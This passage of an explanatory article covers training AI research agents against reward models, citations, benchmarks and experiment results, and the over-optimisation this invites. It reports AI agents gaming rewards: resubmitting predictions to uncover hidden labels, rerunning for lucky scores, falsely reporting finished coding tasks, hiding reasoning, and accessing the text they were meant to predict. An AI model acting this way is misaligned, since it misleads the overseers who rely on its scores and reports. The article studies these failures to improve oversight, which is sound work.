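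It is less clear that the reward model helped. In 400 rounds of circle packing, it rejected 151 ideas. Yu and colleagues report that 108 of these (71.5%) would have led to code that failed, and count this as good accuracy. But the paper gives a success rate of 28.9%, apparently for the ideas that passed the filter, which would mean that 71.1% of those failed too. In that case, rejecting ideas at random would have worked as well. If the 28.9% is instead a share of all ideas, including rejected ones, the filter did help. At a rejection rate of 35%, about 44% of the ideas that ran would have succeeded, compared with 28% of those rejected.

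When this reward model makes a mistake, the agent loses a good idea or wastes some computing time. The mistake can't produce a false result, because the final score comes from running the code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an idea's review score is not the same as its usefulness, and that their reward model is limited to machine learning.

### Citations as the reward

Tong and colleagues used their citation-trained Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, Scientific Thinker generates several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

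After training, the larger of two models beat its untrained version on 81.5% of test papers, by majority vote of three other language models. When Tong and colleagues used a judge without the citation training, the figure was still 73.0%. Two equal models would each win 50%, so most of the improvement didn't need citation data. Training may largely have taught the model to write ideas that language models favour. The researchers didn't test the ideas in experiments, which they list as a limitation.

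### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means pushing a predicted score so far that it rises while the quality it stands for does not. A simple case shows how selection alone makes work look better than it is. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, and both follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring of 100 papers will on average look 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Its true quality will be higher by only

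0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0

standard deviations. A perfect judge would have found a paper that really was 2.5 above average. If the model writes 10,000 papers instead, the winner will look 3.9 standard deviations above average and be about 1.5 above. The extra 9,900 papers do bring a real improvement, but the gap between apparent and true quality grows from 1.5 to 2.3.

Training can do worse than picking the highest-scoring paper, because it isn't limited to the kinds of paper the model already writes. Suppose each unit of extra care in the experiments adds 1 point to both a paper's quality and its score, while each unit of overclaiming adds 1.5 points to the score but takes 0.2 off the quality. If care and overclaiming vary independently by about one unit across the model's ordinary papers, the correlation between score and quality is again close to 0.4. The highest-scoring of 100 papers will have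 more care and more overclaiming than the average paper, and its quality will be about 1 point higher.

Reinforcement learning can keep raising the model's score after its experiments are as careful as it can make them, because the model can still overclaim. Once care has risen by 2 units and overclaiming by 15, the judge scores the model's papers 24.5 points higher than before training, but their quality is 1 point lower. The judge's scores were informative about the original papers, but the trained model writes papers unlike any the judge learned from.

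*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. True reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. It fell under both reinforcement learning and strong selection, but selection usually stops earlier because each further step takes many times more samples.

How far a developer can safely go depends on how much human data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the true improvement can't exceed

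σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in true quality, K measures how far training has moved the model from where it started, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of the compared items that are relevant to a given task. If all of them are relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by less than 40%. Once K passes the limit set by the data, more training brings no further benefit and may do harm.

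The formula closely fitted the results of the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. A language model again replaced the human judges, and its only errors were random, whereas human reviewers share biases.

Training against a score can also remove qualities the score doesn't measure. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason about two research ideas and pick the better one. Late in training, its reasoning grew very long and its reward collapsed. It then cut its output to nine tokens (short pieces of text), just enough for an answer in the required format, and its reward recovered. The model still chose about as well as before, but it no longer gave reasons a person could check.

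### Errors that human reviewers miss

Replacing the reward model with real reviewers wouldn't remove the problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, make this argument about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable model is safe, and they assume the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

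Some parts of research have no clear test of success, and people judge them badly in consistent ways, such as when they decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a larger one. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice, but the training doesn't discourage the others. Suppose an agent's early papers contain ten errors each, of which reviewers would catch five. If training removes four of those five, the papers have fewer errors, but reviewers now miss five out of six instead of five out of ten. Because reviewers find only one error in each paper, the papers look much more reliable than they are.

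Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training may also make the same errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be close to 10%.

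In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but a wrong conclusion about safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This is the main reason Bowkis and colleagues consider alignment a harder case than other research. Their argument is mostly theoretical. They cite current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or falsely report finishing them, but accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

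Bowkis and colleagues draw on several plans for automating alignment research, including one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He distinguishes two ways to judge a piece of work. A person can evaluate the output, for example by checking the claims in a textbook, or the process behind it, by asking who wrote the book and how. Peer reviewers rely on both, because they read the paper but also assume that its author was trying to get things right. That assumption is much weaker for a system that developers trained to win approval, so reviewers have to check its output more closely.

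Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, because much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of judging. Agents could do that part first and help develop better ways to judge the rest. One test is to train an agent on easy problems and see how it does on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard to check. But an agent that has learned to please its graders could pass the same test and fail only on problems whose answers nobody can grade.

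### Research with measurable results

Another reply is to give agents problems where success can be measured directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect labels. A method's score is the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that it closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 65% scores 0.25. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

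The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time, resubmitted their predictions and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. When the researchers applied one of the best methods to a much larger model using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Agents can therefore over-optimise measured results too, although these are harder to game than a reviewer's approval.

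In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner respond directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They chose ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure, so that they could judge fixes by benchmark scores instead of fallible human judgment. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes and built on the best. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one benchmark per problem from them. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

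The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is exaggerated, as the top score among 100 papers would be. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent repeated a run in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none became a reported method.

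Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to measure. Their benchmarks replaced a reviewer's opinion of each method, but a person still had to decide what to measure, how much harm to other abilities to tolerate, and whether the benchmarks were good enough. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability because drops of that size were within its margin of error.

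### Other sources of reward

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rewards from real experiments. Their system turned a model's ideas into code, ran the code on graphics cards and reported the results. In one task, which was to improve the training of a small mathematics model, a search that built on the best earlier ideas raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution from a graduate class (68.8%). In another, the same search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

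Reinforcement learning with the same rewards worked less well. It raised the average result but not the best one, which matters more in research, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Si and colleagues also had to lock the evaluation code after early versions of the system produced models that had access to the text they were meant to predict. These rewards need a question with a numerical answer, which many papers don't have.

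Formal proofs in a language such as Lean give an even clearer reward, though someone still has to choose which theorems are worth proving. Developers already train models with this reward. Tong and colleagues attribute large gains in mathematics and programming to rewards from answer keys, software tests and formal checkers.

*Fresh human reviews.* Developers can collect new reviews as the writer changes and retrain the reward model on them, so that it learns about the writer's latest ways of earning undeserved reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey covers large models in general. Reviews of papers cost far more than ratings of chatbot answers.

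A cheaper use of new reviews is to decide when to stop training. A developer could send 40 papers to reviewers after each stage and stop once human scores level off while predicted scores keep rising. At four reviews per paper and $400 a review, each stage would cost $64,000. If a paper's score typically differs from the average by about one point, the average of 40 papers has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one in CycleResearcher.

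Reviewers could also earn money for each error they find, instead of for an overall opinion. This targets the errors that ordinary reviewers miss, but it also rewards people for reporting trivial or doubtful ones, so someone else has to confirm each report. Models respond to such rewards in a similar way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the criticisms in human critiques learned to write far too many criticisms. When the researchers changed the reward to discourage this, it began to repeat the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, as future work, a related test in which one team hides errors in a set of papers and another looks for them with AI help.

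Developers can also base rewards on what later happens to a paper, such as how often it is cited. Scientific Thinker only partly tests this approach, because its judge predicted citations for the new ideas instead of waiting for actual ones.

Replication is a better test of correctness because another team repeats the experiment, and persuasive writing can't change the result. But it is too slow to provide the thousands of scores a training run may need, and it would often cost more than the $2,400 estimated earlier for a careful check of a paper's code and data. Developers could train a model on past replications to predict which new results would hold up, but the AI researcher would then be learning to satisfy a prediction again.
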